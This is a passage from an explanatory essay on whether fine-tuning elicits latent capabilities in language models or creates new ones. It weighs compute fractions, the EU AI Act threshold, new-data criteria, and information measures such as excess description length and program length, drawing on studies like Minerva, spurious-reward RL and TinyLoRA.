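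Composer 1.5 may not be typical, and most developers don't publish comparable figures. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains in capability to more compute for reinforcement learning. However, Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, describes the data on how such training scales as thin. Training times like those given earlier for Olmo 3 can't substitute for compute figures, because Olmo 3's later stages often ran on fewer chips.

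Even chip time would overstate the compute fraction. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that developers get 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the time writing attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A reinforcement learning run with a compute fraction of 50% would then take as much chip time as all of pretraining.

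Using a high fraction of compute for fine-tuning is weak evidence that fine-tuning creates capabilities. A model may write thousands of tokens in an attempt at a problem and get back only a mark of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. A developer could use an enormous amount of compute this way to make a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. The high fraction therefore gives only weak support to a defender of the compute criterion who accepts the earlier evidence and says that fine-tuning used to elicit capabilities and now increasingly creates them.

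### The EU's one-third threshold

European regulators use a version of the compute criterion to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes an existing model becomes a provider only if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

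The underlying legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and using more than a third of the original training compute creates a presumption that it does. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a company modifying a model with systemic risk could use about ten times that much before reaching the first of these thresholds.

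InstructGPT's 1.8% is far below the one-third threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to reach it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company that trained another developer's model as heavily as Cursor trained Composer 1.5 would easily exceed it.

The rule is better at assigning responsibility than at testing whether a capability is new. It applies only to downstream companies. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never produces a new model for legal purposes, however much compute it takes. The same fine-tune can therefore have different legal effects depending on who runs it, even though it would change the model's abilities in the same way.

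The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The Commission chose it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to review them as technology and the market change.

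### The same fine-tune on a larger base

The criterion uses fine-tuning compute as a fraction of pretraining compute, so the same amount of fine-tuning can be classified differently depending on the model. Tay and colleagues gave two sizes of PaLM similar amounts of extra training. The 62-billion-parameter version received 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.0% of its pretraining compute, and the 540-billion-parameter version received 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.1%. With a cutoff of 0.5%, only the larger model's extra training would count as elicitation.

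The larger model may have had more to elicit, but the same cutoff can misclassify other fine-tunes. Suppose a company fine-tunes two models on the same 5 billion tokens of private records, which neither has seen before. If one model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens and the other on 10 trillion, the records amount to 1% of the first model's pretraining data and 0.05% of the second's. The cutoff would then classify the fine-tune as creation for the first model and elicitation for the second, even though both had to learn the contents of the records from scratch.

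Compute is a reasonable rule of thumb, because models with more pretraining usually know more and so have less to learn from fine-tuning. But this uses compute as a proxy for what the model knows, and the proxy is wrong in the example of the private records.

Replacing the fraction with an absolute amount of compute doesn't help. Davidson and colleagues' figures for GPT Neo, a family of small language models, imply that training the smallest from scratch took about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a sixteenth of what Tay and colleagues spent on fine-tuning the largest PaLM into U-PaLM. Under any absolute cutoff that made U-PaLM a case of elicitation, training a small model from scratch would also be elicitation.

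### Compute that went into the data

The fraction also leaves out the work that went into producing the fine-tuning data. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that its fine-tuning took about 2.5% of its original training compute and improved it as much as training with ten times the compute would have. They point out that this method can't improve the largest models, because it requires a better model as the teacher.

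Including the compute used to train the teacher, GPT-4, would greatly increase Orca's total. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, about 250 times the 8 × 10²² that went into Orca's base model. But attributing all of it to Orca seems wrong, since GPT-4 had many other uses and most of what it learned never appeared in Orca's data. Including only the compute GPT-4 used to write the answers counts too little, because it leaves out the training that made the answers good. The same problem arises with human teachers, whose education isn't measured in FLOP.

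Fine-tunes without a teacher are easier to judge. In one method that Davidson and colleagues review, a model writes coding puzzles and solutions, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on those that work. This took about 0.04% of the original compute and improved the smallest model by more than a 22-fold increase in training compute would have. Elicitation is a more plausible explanation here than for Orca because the model wrote the solutions itself, although the checker still supplied some outside information.

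### Cheap facts

A fine-tune can have a tiny compute fraction and still give a model information that its pretraining could not have included. Suppose a developer takes a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on a 1,000-token report of yesterday's election, repeated 100 times. The compute fraction is a millionth of one per cent, but the model can now name the winner. Before the fine-tune, no prompt could have reliably drawn out that answer unless it contained the result.

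Many of the exams used to compare AI with professionals test both skills and knowledge of facts. A doctor or a model that reasons well but has never heard of a new drug will get the question about it wrong. Restricting the criterion to skills, on the grounds that skills take practice while facts can be picked up at once, would therefore leave out part of what these exams test.

Some skills may also require little compute. When a text had a marked blank in the middle, PaLM ignored the marker and continued from the end, because no such marker had appeared in its training data. U-PaLM, which is PaLM trained with 0.1% more compute, could fill in the blank, and even several at once. Tay and colleagues describe this as a new ability. It may instead have been a new way of using PaLM's existing knowledge of how texts go, but the amount of compute doesn't show which.

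## New data as the criterion, tested on mathematical training

Fine-tuning a model on yesterday's election report takes almost no compute but still gives it information it lacked. This suggests judging a fine-tune by what its data contain instead of by how much compute it takes. By this criterion, a fine-tune creates a capability to the extent that its data contain facts or methods the base model lacked, and elicits one to the extent that the base model already had them.

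Unlike the compute fraction, this criterion treats the private records as equally new to both models. It also allows one fine-tune to do some revealing and some creating, as most probably do.

The criterion mentions methods as well as facts because facts alone would not be enough for mathematics. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the reason as H(Y | X) = 0, which means that for a given question X, there is no uncertainty about the answer Y. In this strict sense, the answer key to a mathematics test contains no information beyond the questions. A model that fails the test lacks a method for getting from the questions to the answers.

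### Minerva

Minerva, a Google model from 2022, is long out of date at mathematics, but it is a good test of the criterion because its developers recorded what they added and whether it was already in PaLM's training data. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued PaLM's training on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text, about half from web pages with mathematical content and half from scientific papers, with a little general text mixed in. They list neither technical source as present in PaLM's pretraining, and they took care to keep the formulas in the web pages intact.

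The largest version trained on 26 billion tokens, which is 3.3% of the 780 billion that *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) gives for PaLM's pretraining. InstructGPT's compute fraction was 1.8%, so a cutoff of 5% would put the two fine-tunes in the same class, even though one consisted largely of new mathematics and the other taught a model to follow requests.

These are the scores on MATH, the set of competition problems:

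| Parameters | Tokens of continued training | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the last column, the model wrote 64 solutions to each problem (256 for the two smaller versions) and gave the most common final answer. This voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers seldom match.

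The new text seems to have mattered a great deal, since the middle-sized Minerva scored three times as high as a PaLM nearly nine times its size. The prompt for MATH included four worked examples, so PaLM probably did not score low just because it misinterpreted the request. Minerva had not simply memorised the test either. When Lewkowycz and colleagues changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems that the middle-sized version had solved, it did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals.

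The gain was much smaller where PaLM was already competent. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, the largest model improved from 56.5% to 58.8%, while voting alone raised the original PaLM to 74.4%. This roughly fits the criterion, since general web text probably covers simple word problems better than competition algebra. But the 62-billion-parameter version gained 19 points on GSM8K, so the pattern does not hold at every size.

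Some of Minerva's improvement on MATH was probably elicitation. PaLM's pretraining data included books, Wikipedia and computer code, so PaLM had already been trained on plenty of mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning PaLM on MATH's own training problems improved its score significantly, while the same fine-tuning did not improve Minerva's. Those 7,500 problems could hardly have taught PaLM school mathematics from nothing, so it must have learned some already.

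### Six students and an hour

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MATH, also reports human baselines for it. Six university students had an hour to solve 20 of the problems, calculating by hand. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who scored 18, or 90%, had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost marks only through minor arithmetic errors.

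After its extra training, Minerva passed the doctoral student's 40% only with voting, and it never came near 90%. Of the 41.5 points between PaLM's score and Minerva's best, training contributed 24.8 and voting 16.7, if we count training first. Lewkowycz and colleagues give no MATH score for PaLM with voting, so we can't calculate the split with voting first. But voting alone would almost certainly not have brought PaLM to 40%, because PaLM needed 4.5 times its score to get there, and voting multiplied the Minerva models' scores by only 1.5 to 1.8.

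The doctoral student's 40% score is also imprecise. With only 20 problems, it has a standard error of about 11 points (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.11), so the student may have been no better than Minerva without voting. This uncertainty matters to anyone who uses Minerva's improvement to measure how fast AI crossed the human range. A better baseline is Poland's national mathematics exam, which about 270,000 students take each year. The middle-sized Minerva scored 57% on it, equal to the national average in 2021, and the largest scored 65%.

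Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if existing trends continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Minerva had 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues also predicted that progress would require new algorithms, but Minerva used ordinary next-token prediction on better-chosen text, plus voting among its sampled answers.

### Gains from almost no data

Several experiments since 2025 have found that training on a tiny set of examples can produce large gains in mathematics, which suggests that such gains do not always depend on new material.

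In *LIMO* (2025), a model trained on a few hundred worked examples beat models trained on 100 times as much data by 40.5 percentage points on unfamiliar tests. *LIMO* extends LIMA's explanation to reasoning and proposes that pretraining has already supplied the mathematical knowledge, while the examples show the model how to use it. A few hundred examples can't contain much mathematics, but these spelled out the reasoning in detail and might have taught a habit such as checking each step. That habit would count as a new method if the base model lacked it.

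Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, got by with a single problem. It asks for the wind speed that would exert a certain pressure on a sail. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could usually do everything except the last step, which is to take the cube root of 2,048. The correct answer is about 12.7, and the model gave it in 57.8% of its attempts. The answer key said 12.8. So the one fact in the training data was slightly wrong, and training on it still doubled the model's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem portion of MATH:

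| What Wang and colleagues did | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 36.0% |
| put the sail problem in the prompt as an example, with no training | 59.0% |
| trained for 20 steps to make the output more varied, with no reward | 63.4% |
| rewarded any answer to the sail problem in a readable format | 65.4% |
| rewarded the keyed answer to the sail problem | 72.8% |
| rewarded right answers to 1,209 problems | 73.6% |

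Most of the 37-point gain had little to do with mathematics. The base model put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time, and rewarding it for a readable answer, right or wrong, produced 29 of those points. Wang and colleagues think the rest may reflect better reasoning, but the model can't have learned new methods from a problem it could already almost solve.

Training raised this model's score from just below the doctoral student's to about the level of the two students who liked mathematics, who got 14 and 15 out of 20. It is much more plausible that the first score understated the model's ability than that the model learned so much from one problem about a sail. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also raise scores in physics, chemistry and biology, which such a problem could not teach.

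In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's attempts at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. The model still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the algorithm's limit on how far one update can change a probability. They argue that this limit works unevenly and so amplifies whatever the model was already likely to do.

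### The dispute over random rewards

One explanation that other researchers soon proposed is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, reports that a Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions, while a Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that rewarding incorrect answers improved Qwen3-8B but did not help Llama or OLMo models, and attributes this to memorised answers. If that is right, the training did elicit something the model already had, but it was closer to recalling answers than to doing mathematics.

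The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in such papers with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training. This objection is serious for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model scored 51.0% in Wang and colleagues' tests before training, but 69.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it the questions with no template. With the sail problem in its prompt, it scored 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached by training on that problem. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues themselves describe a "spurious" prompt that improved the same model's score by 19.4% without any training.

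The effect is also much weaker, or even harmful, in other models. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score only from 40.8% to 46.4%. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reproduced the Qwen gains with random rewards on 100 mathematical prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, the Qwen model's MATH score barely rose and its score on another set of competition problems fell. In an Olmo 3 model already fine-tuned on examples, random rewards on 100 mathematical prompts cut the GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%.

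Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen the model's existing tendencies, for better or worse, and create no new capabilities. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar process when the answer key consists of the model's own errors. The model earns rewards easily, becomes more confident in its mistakes and gets less accurate.

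Mao and colleagues' results are hard to explain by contamination or by anything peculiar to Qwen, because they used OLMo-2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, and generated new arithmetic problems for it. At the end of pretraining, random rewards raised the model's score by only 4.3 points on average. After another 5 billion tokens of midtraining, which included text focused on particular tasks, random rewards raised the score by 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. But the effect was unstable. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve midtraining checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and at one of them the score fell by 11.8 points.

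Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. The best run is a generous measure because picking it requires the answer key. But the contrast suggests that a reminder of what kind of task to attempt can be enough to improve results.

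Gupta and Joshi concluded in October 2026 that the cause remains an open question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation: stronger models benefit because they make fewer wrong attempts that could earn a reward by chance. The dispute matters less for deciding whether training elicits or creates a capability. Random rewards may bring out memorised answers, a readable format or sound reasoning, but the model doesn't learn mathematics from the rewards under any of these accounts.

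Other rewards can convey new methods, so the criterion has to count those rewards as data. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen model on one hard competition problem, which it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the right final answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for each of five steps towards the solution raised it to 92.2%. The designers of the second reward had built the outline of a solution into it, and the model could learn that outline without reading it.

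### A model trained on its own labels

Another way to keep new answers out of a fine-tune is to have the model supply them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this for tasks with true-or-false labels, such as judging whether a solution to a word problem is correct. Their algorithm searches for a set of labelled examples D with a high value of

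U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each example, the model reads the rest of the labelled set and assigns a probability to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled "true". The number α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), the search could score well by giving every example the same label.

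The search goes like this:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations and choose the one with the highest U(D).
4. Keep the change if U(D) has risen. If it has fallen by an amount Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T gets smaller as the search goes on.
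5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

The fourth step lets the search recover from bad early labels. A change that lowers U(D) by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 10, but only a 0.7% chance when T is 1.

The method works about as well as training on correct labels. A Llama model judging solutions to GSM8K problems scored 77.0% after training on its own labels and 78.1% after training on the correct ones. Wen and colleagues can't rule out contamination, because they have no access to Llama's pretraining data. But the method also worked on data for a Claude assistant that were certainly not in that model's pretraining.

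In one task, the model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators labelled 100 pairs and got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. After training on its own labels, the model got 80%, the same as with correct labels. This training used no correct labels, so the skill must have come from pretraining. Five annotators with no stated expertise are a weak baseline, though, and a specialist in writing style might have done better.

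The method failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They paired poems so that exactly one in each pair contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than guesses.

The failure exposes a gap in the criterion. Any language model can recognise the word "sun", but this one lacked the information that its trainers wanted poems about the sun. Fine-tuning on correct labels would have supplied that information, which counts as new data, but it would be odd to say that the fine-tuning had created the ability to recognise the word. The criterion should therefore count information about how to do a task, but not information about which task someone wants done, although in practice a set of examples usually contains both.

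### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Distillation is the clearest case of fine-tuning that imports an ability, because the teacher demonstrably has the ability and the developers can inspect everything the student learns from.

DeepSeek used long, written-out reasoning to distil its R1 model into a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this model scored 71.0% on MATH-500 with no further training, compared with 36.0% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A reward for readable answers would close most of that gap, so it is more informative to compare the models after reinforcement learning on the same 1,209 problems. The distilled model then averaged 49.1% across six mathematical tests, and the ordinary one 35.9%. On the hardest test, the 2025 AIME competition, their best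 scores were 26.2% and 11.3%. The training had improved both models but left the distilled one well ahead, which suggests that distillation had added something that this training could not bring out of the ordinary model.

Distillation gives a student model a new ability only if the teacher's outputs demonstrate something the student could not already do. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned their Llama models on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model extensively trained on human feedback. These labels worked less well than the Llama models' own labels on all four tasks in the comparison. The scores for telling true claims from common misconceptions were 81.9% with GPT-4o's labels and 90.9% with the model's own.

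### What the base model has already read

Lewkowycz and colleagues could list which of their texts were new to PaLM because Google had trained both PaLM and Minerva. Outsiders can rarely do this, and it has become harder since developers began including mathematics problems, worked solutions and instructions in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues disclosed that they did so for Olmo 3, but Liu and colleagues could only infer it for Qwen2.5 from the models' behavior. If a developer keeps its pretraining data secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a set of worked problems is new to its model or repeats what the model was already trained on.

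Checking would be hard even for someone with all the data. To look for copied problems in Minerva's mathematical web pages, Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the model had solved confidently, had a program find the 250 most similar documents, and read those by hand. They found none of the 100 questions. Such a search can find a copied question, but it would probably miss the same method in different notation or in a different sort of problem.

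A model may also fail to learn something in its pretraining data. If a theorem appeared once among trillions of tokens, the model may not be able to use it, and fine-tuning on that theorem could teach the model something even though the text was not new. Conversely, a model may be able to work out a result that appeared nowhere in its data. The criterion therefore has to compare the fine-tuning data with what the model has learned, which the pretraining data indicates only roughly.

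In Mao and colleagues' experiments with correct rewards, an OLMo-2 checkpoint from early in pretraining gained 0.4 points from reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points from the same training. Two other checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs ended at 8.5% and 55%. No one could have predicted these differences by inspecting the fine-tuning problems, because every checkpoint was trained on the same ones.

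## Counting the information a fine-tune adds

Mao and colleagues' checkpoints show that what a data set adds depends on the model as well as the data. One way to account for this is to use the model to measure how many bits of the data it could not already predict. If a few bits produce a large gain, the model presumably already contained the rest of the information needed for it.

### Alice, Bob and excess description length

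Excess description length, or EDL, is based on a link between prediction and compression. Messages take fewer bits on average when likely ones get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes. The best code uses −log₂ p bits for an answer to which the model gives probability p. This is also the model's cross-entropy loss on that answer, so the loss is the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone with the same model.

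Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with a story about two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice has n questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions. She wants him to end up with the same fine-tuned model as hers, but she doesn't want to send him billions of weights. Instead, they do this:

1. Alice encodes the first answer using the base model and sends it, at a cost equal to the model's loss on that answer.
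2. Bob decodes it with his copy.
3. Both train their copies on that question and answer, so the copies stay identical.
4. Alice encodes the next answer with the updated model, and they continue to the end of the set.

If the model is learning, later answers take fewer bits to send. Once Bob has all the answers, he can train on them again as often as Alice did without needing any more bits from her.

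Alice's total includes some bits that the model never learns to predict. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract n times L, the fine-tuned model's average loss on new questions of the same kind:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i just before the model trains on it.

Suppose there are 100 examples, and the loss starts at 3 bits per example and ends at 0.5. In one fine-tune, the loss drops to 0.5 right after the first example. Alice sends 3 + 99 × 0.5 = 52.5 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.5 leaves an EDL of 2.5 bits. In another, the loss falls steadily and averages 1.75 bits, so she sends 175 bits and the EDL is about 125. The two fine-tunes use the same amount of data and compute and start and end at the same loss, but the second model had to absorb about fifty times as much information as the first.

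### What the measure counts

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show how EDL behaves. If the answers are coin flips, each takes one bit to encode, so a thousand take 1,000 bits. New flips still take one bit each after training, so the EDL is zero. The model may have memorised all thousand, but this doesn't help it predict the next one. Memorising the answer key to a test likewise adds nothing to EDL, as long as the evaluator measures the final loss on different questions.

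At the other extreme, a single example may be enough to show a model which kind of reply someone wants. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may rule out all but one kind. Suppose a model gives equal weight to eight rules, only one of which answers "yes" to a certain question. If the right answer is "yes", learning it provides −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of information, and the model can then apply the right rule to every later question. Donoway and colleagues' cap of one bit per yes-or-no answer holds only on average, since "yes" provides three bits here and "no" would have provided about 0.2.

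EDL also handles the poems about the sun without the exception that the new-data criterion needed, because picking out one simple preference should take only a few bits.

Many tasks require a model to learn a lot of separate things. Donoway and colleagues imagine K concepts, with each example drawn at random from one of them. A model that has met a concept has a loss Δ bits lower on questions about it. On average, after n examples,

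EDL = KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a Δ of 2 bits, the formula gives these figures:

| Examples | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 50 | 18 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 179 | 107 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 1,000 | 200 bits | 0.20 bits |

The first ten examples cover about ten of the hundred concepts, but most new questions concern the other ninety, so the model's predictions hardly improve. The gain per example rises until the examples have covered most of the concepts, then falls as new examples start to repeat what the model has learned.

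A model that needs only a hint shows no such rise. In the earlier example, the EDL would stay at 2.5 bits no matter how many training examples followed the first, so the EDL per example could only fall. Donoway and colleagues therefore propose plotting EDL per example against the size of the data set. A curve that falls from the start suggests elicitation, and one that rises first suggests teaching.

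Learning the answer format can distort the start of the curve. A model may quickly learn to write "The answer is" before each answer but only slowly learn to get the answers right. EDL per example can then fall while the model learns the format and rise later as it learns the skill. An evaluator with only a few examples would see only the fall and mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

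### Experiments with bits and parameters

*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion experimental paper, applies EDL to several model families and to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had the capability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a capability the model lacked to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

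The best evidence comes from experiments that changed what a model had learned beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that after they taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, a later task became a matter of elicitation rather than teaching and took 10 to 100 times less information. Researchers usually have to guess whether a base model has a skill, but here they knew because they had taught it. Most fine-tunes that people argue about are less clear-cut, because the base model has probably learned some of what the task requires.

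Another approach is to limit how much a fine-tune can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can hold only 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. The random choice matters because a careful search for the best parameters could itself have added information about the task.

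### Why rewards needed fewer parameters than examples

Morris and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters to 13 with TinyLoRA, a variant of LoRA. It finds the strongest directions in each of the model's existing weight matrices and recombines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the few numbers that control the mixture, and all the layers can share them.

They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, starting from a Qwen2.5 model that had already had instruction tuning:

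| Trained parameters | Trained by reward | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The models trained on examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the performance of the reward-trained models. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, such as its phrasing and layout. The loss covers every token, so the model has to use some of its few trainable parameters to learn these details.

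In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, so all outside information about the task comes from the rewards. Whatever helps produce right answers is rewarded consistently, while irrelevant details average out over many attempts. In the GSM8K run, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem per pass, so it received 90,000 rewards. The 13 parameters could store at most 208 bits of the information from those rewards.

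Morris and colleagues suggest that so few bits can be enough because the model already had the knowledge and needed only to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers, which are known to help with mathematics. The gain on GSM8K may also be smaller than it looks. In their second set of experiments, they report a score of 88.2% for the same starting model, and training 13 parameters raised it only to 91.8%. The gain was larger on the harder problems of MATH-500, where the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6%. Across six mathematical tests, training the 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

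The result depends heavily on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar pattern for training examples. Fine-tuning on 29 written-out solutions from DeepSeek's R1 restored much of the reasoning performance of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

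If those 29 solutions contained the whole ability, the smaller models should have benefited too. The large model must have contributed something, but that doesn't mean it could already reason this way. It may just have been better at learning from examples, like the Spanish speaker who picks up Italian quickly.

### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information by the length of a computer program. They define three quantities for a task T and a target score δ:

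- C(T_δ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ.
- C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can use a model with weights θ.
- I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about doing the task at that level.

A program that solved 90% of school word problems without a model would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. A program that could use a model might need only a few lines of code and a good prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis in these terms, as the claim that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

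No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so they looked for the shortest programs they could find. The length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound on C(T_δ | θ). They counted the Python script and any data or weights stored with it, but not the standard software libraries.

Some of their programs put examples in the prompt, some fine-tune the model on a few stored examples, and others add stored adapter weights. To save space, the programs use the model itself to compress the text they store, much as Alice does, but they must include the questions as well as the answers. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on stored examples among those of medium length, and stored weights among the longest.

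On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Most of those bits had nothing to do with mathematics, because the script alone takes between 2,832 and 3,704 bits in programs that use prompts or stored examples. That leaves roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for information about the task.

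Other tasks gave similar results with programs of different lengths. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller Olmo 3 model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. The best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase", required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits.

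### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the search with random weights, with pretrained models, and with models that had finished post-training. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, so these programs could not do the task without a trained model. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them much easier to reach.

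They acknowledge that the post-training data included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the change. A model already trained on a task can do it with a shorter program, because its weights now contain information the program would otherwise have to supply. A shorter program after post-training therefore shows that the ability has become easier to access, but doesn't show where it came from.

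The best scores rose as well. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K after pretraining and 82.8% after post-training. If post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach, a long enough program should have brought the pretrained model to 82.8%, but none of those tested did. Before post-training, SmolLM3 also trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens in midtraining and related stages, which is plenty of data from which to learn something new.

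### Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tests *LIMA*'s original version of the hypothesis by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D, roughly following the power law P ∝ D^(1/b), with the constant b fitted to each case. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept declining as the number of examples grew into the thousands.

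The same experiments cast doubt on using preferences as evidence for the hypothesis. On GSM8K, the copy of Llama trained on *LIMA*'s examples got only 14.7% of answers right, compared with 46.5% for the copy trained on mathematical examples. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the *LIMA* copy's answers 84% of the time. If a judge rewards a helpful tone, its preferences can easily make it seem that the model only needed to learn style.

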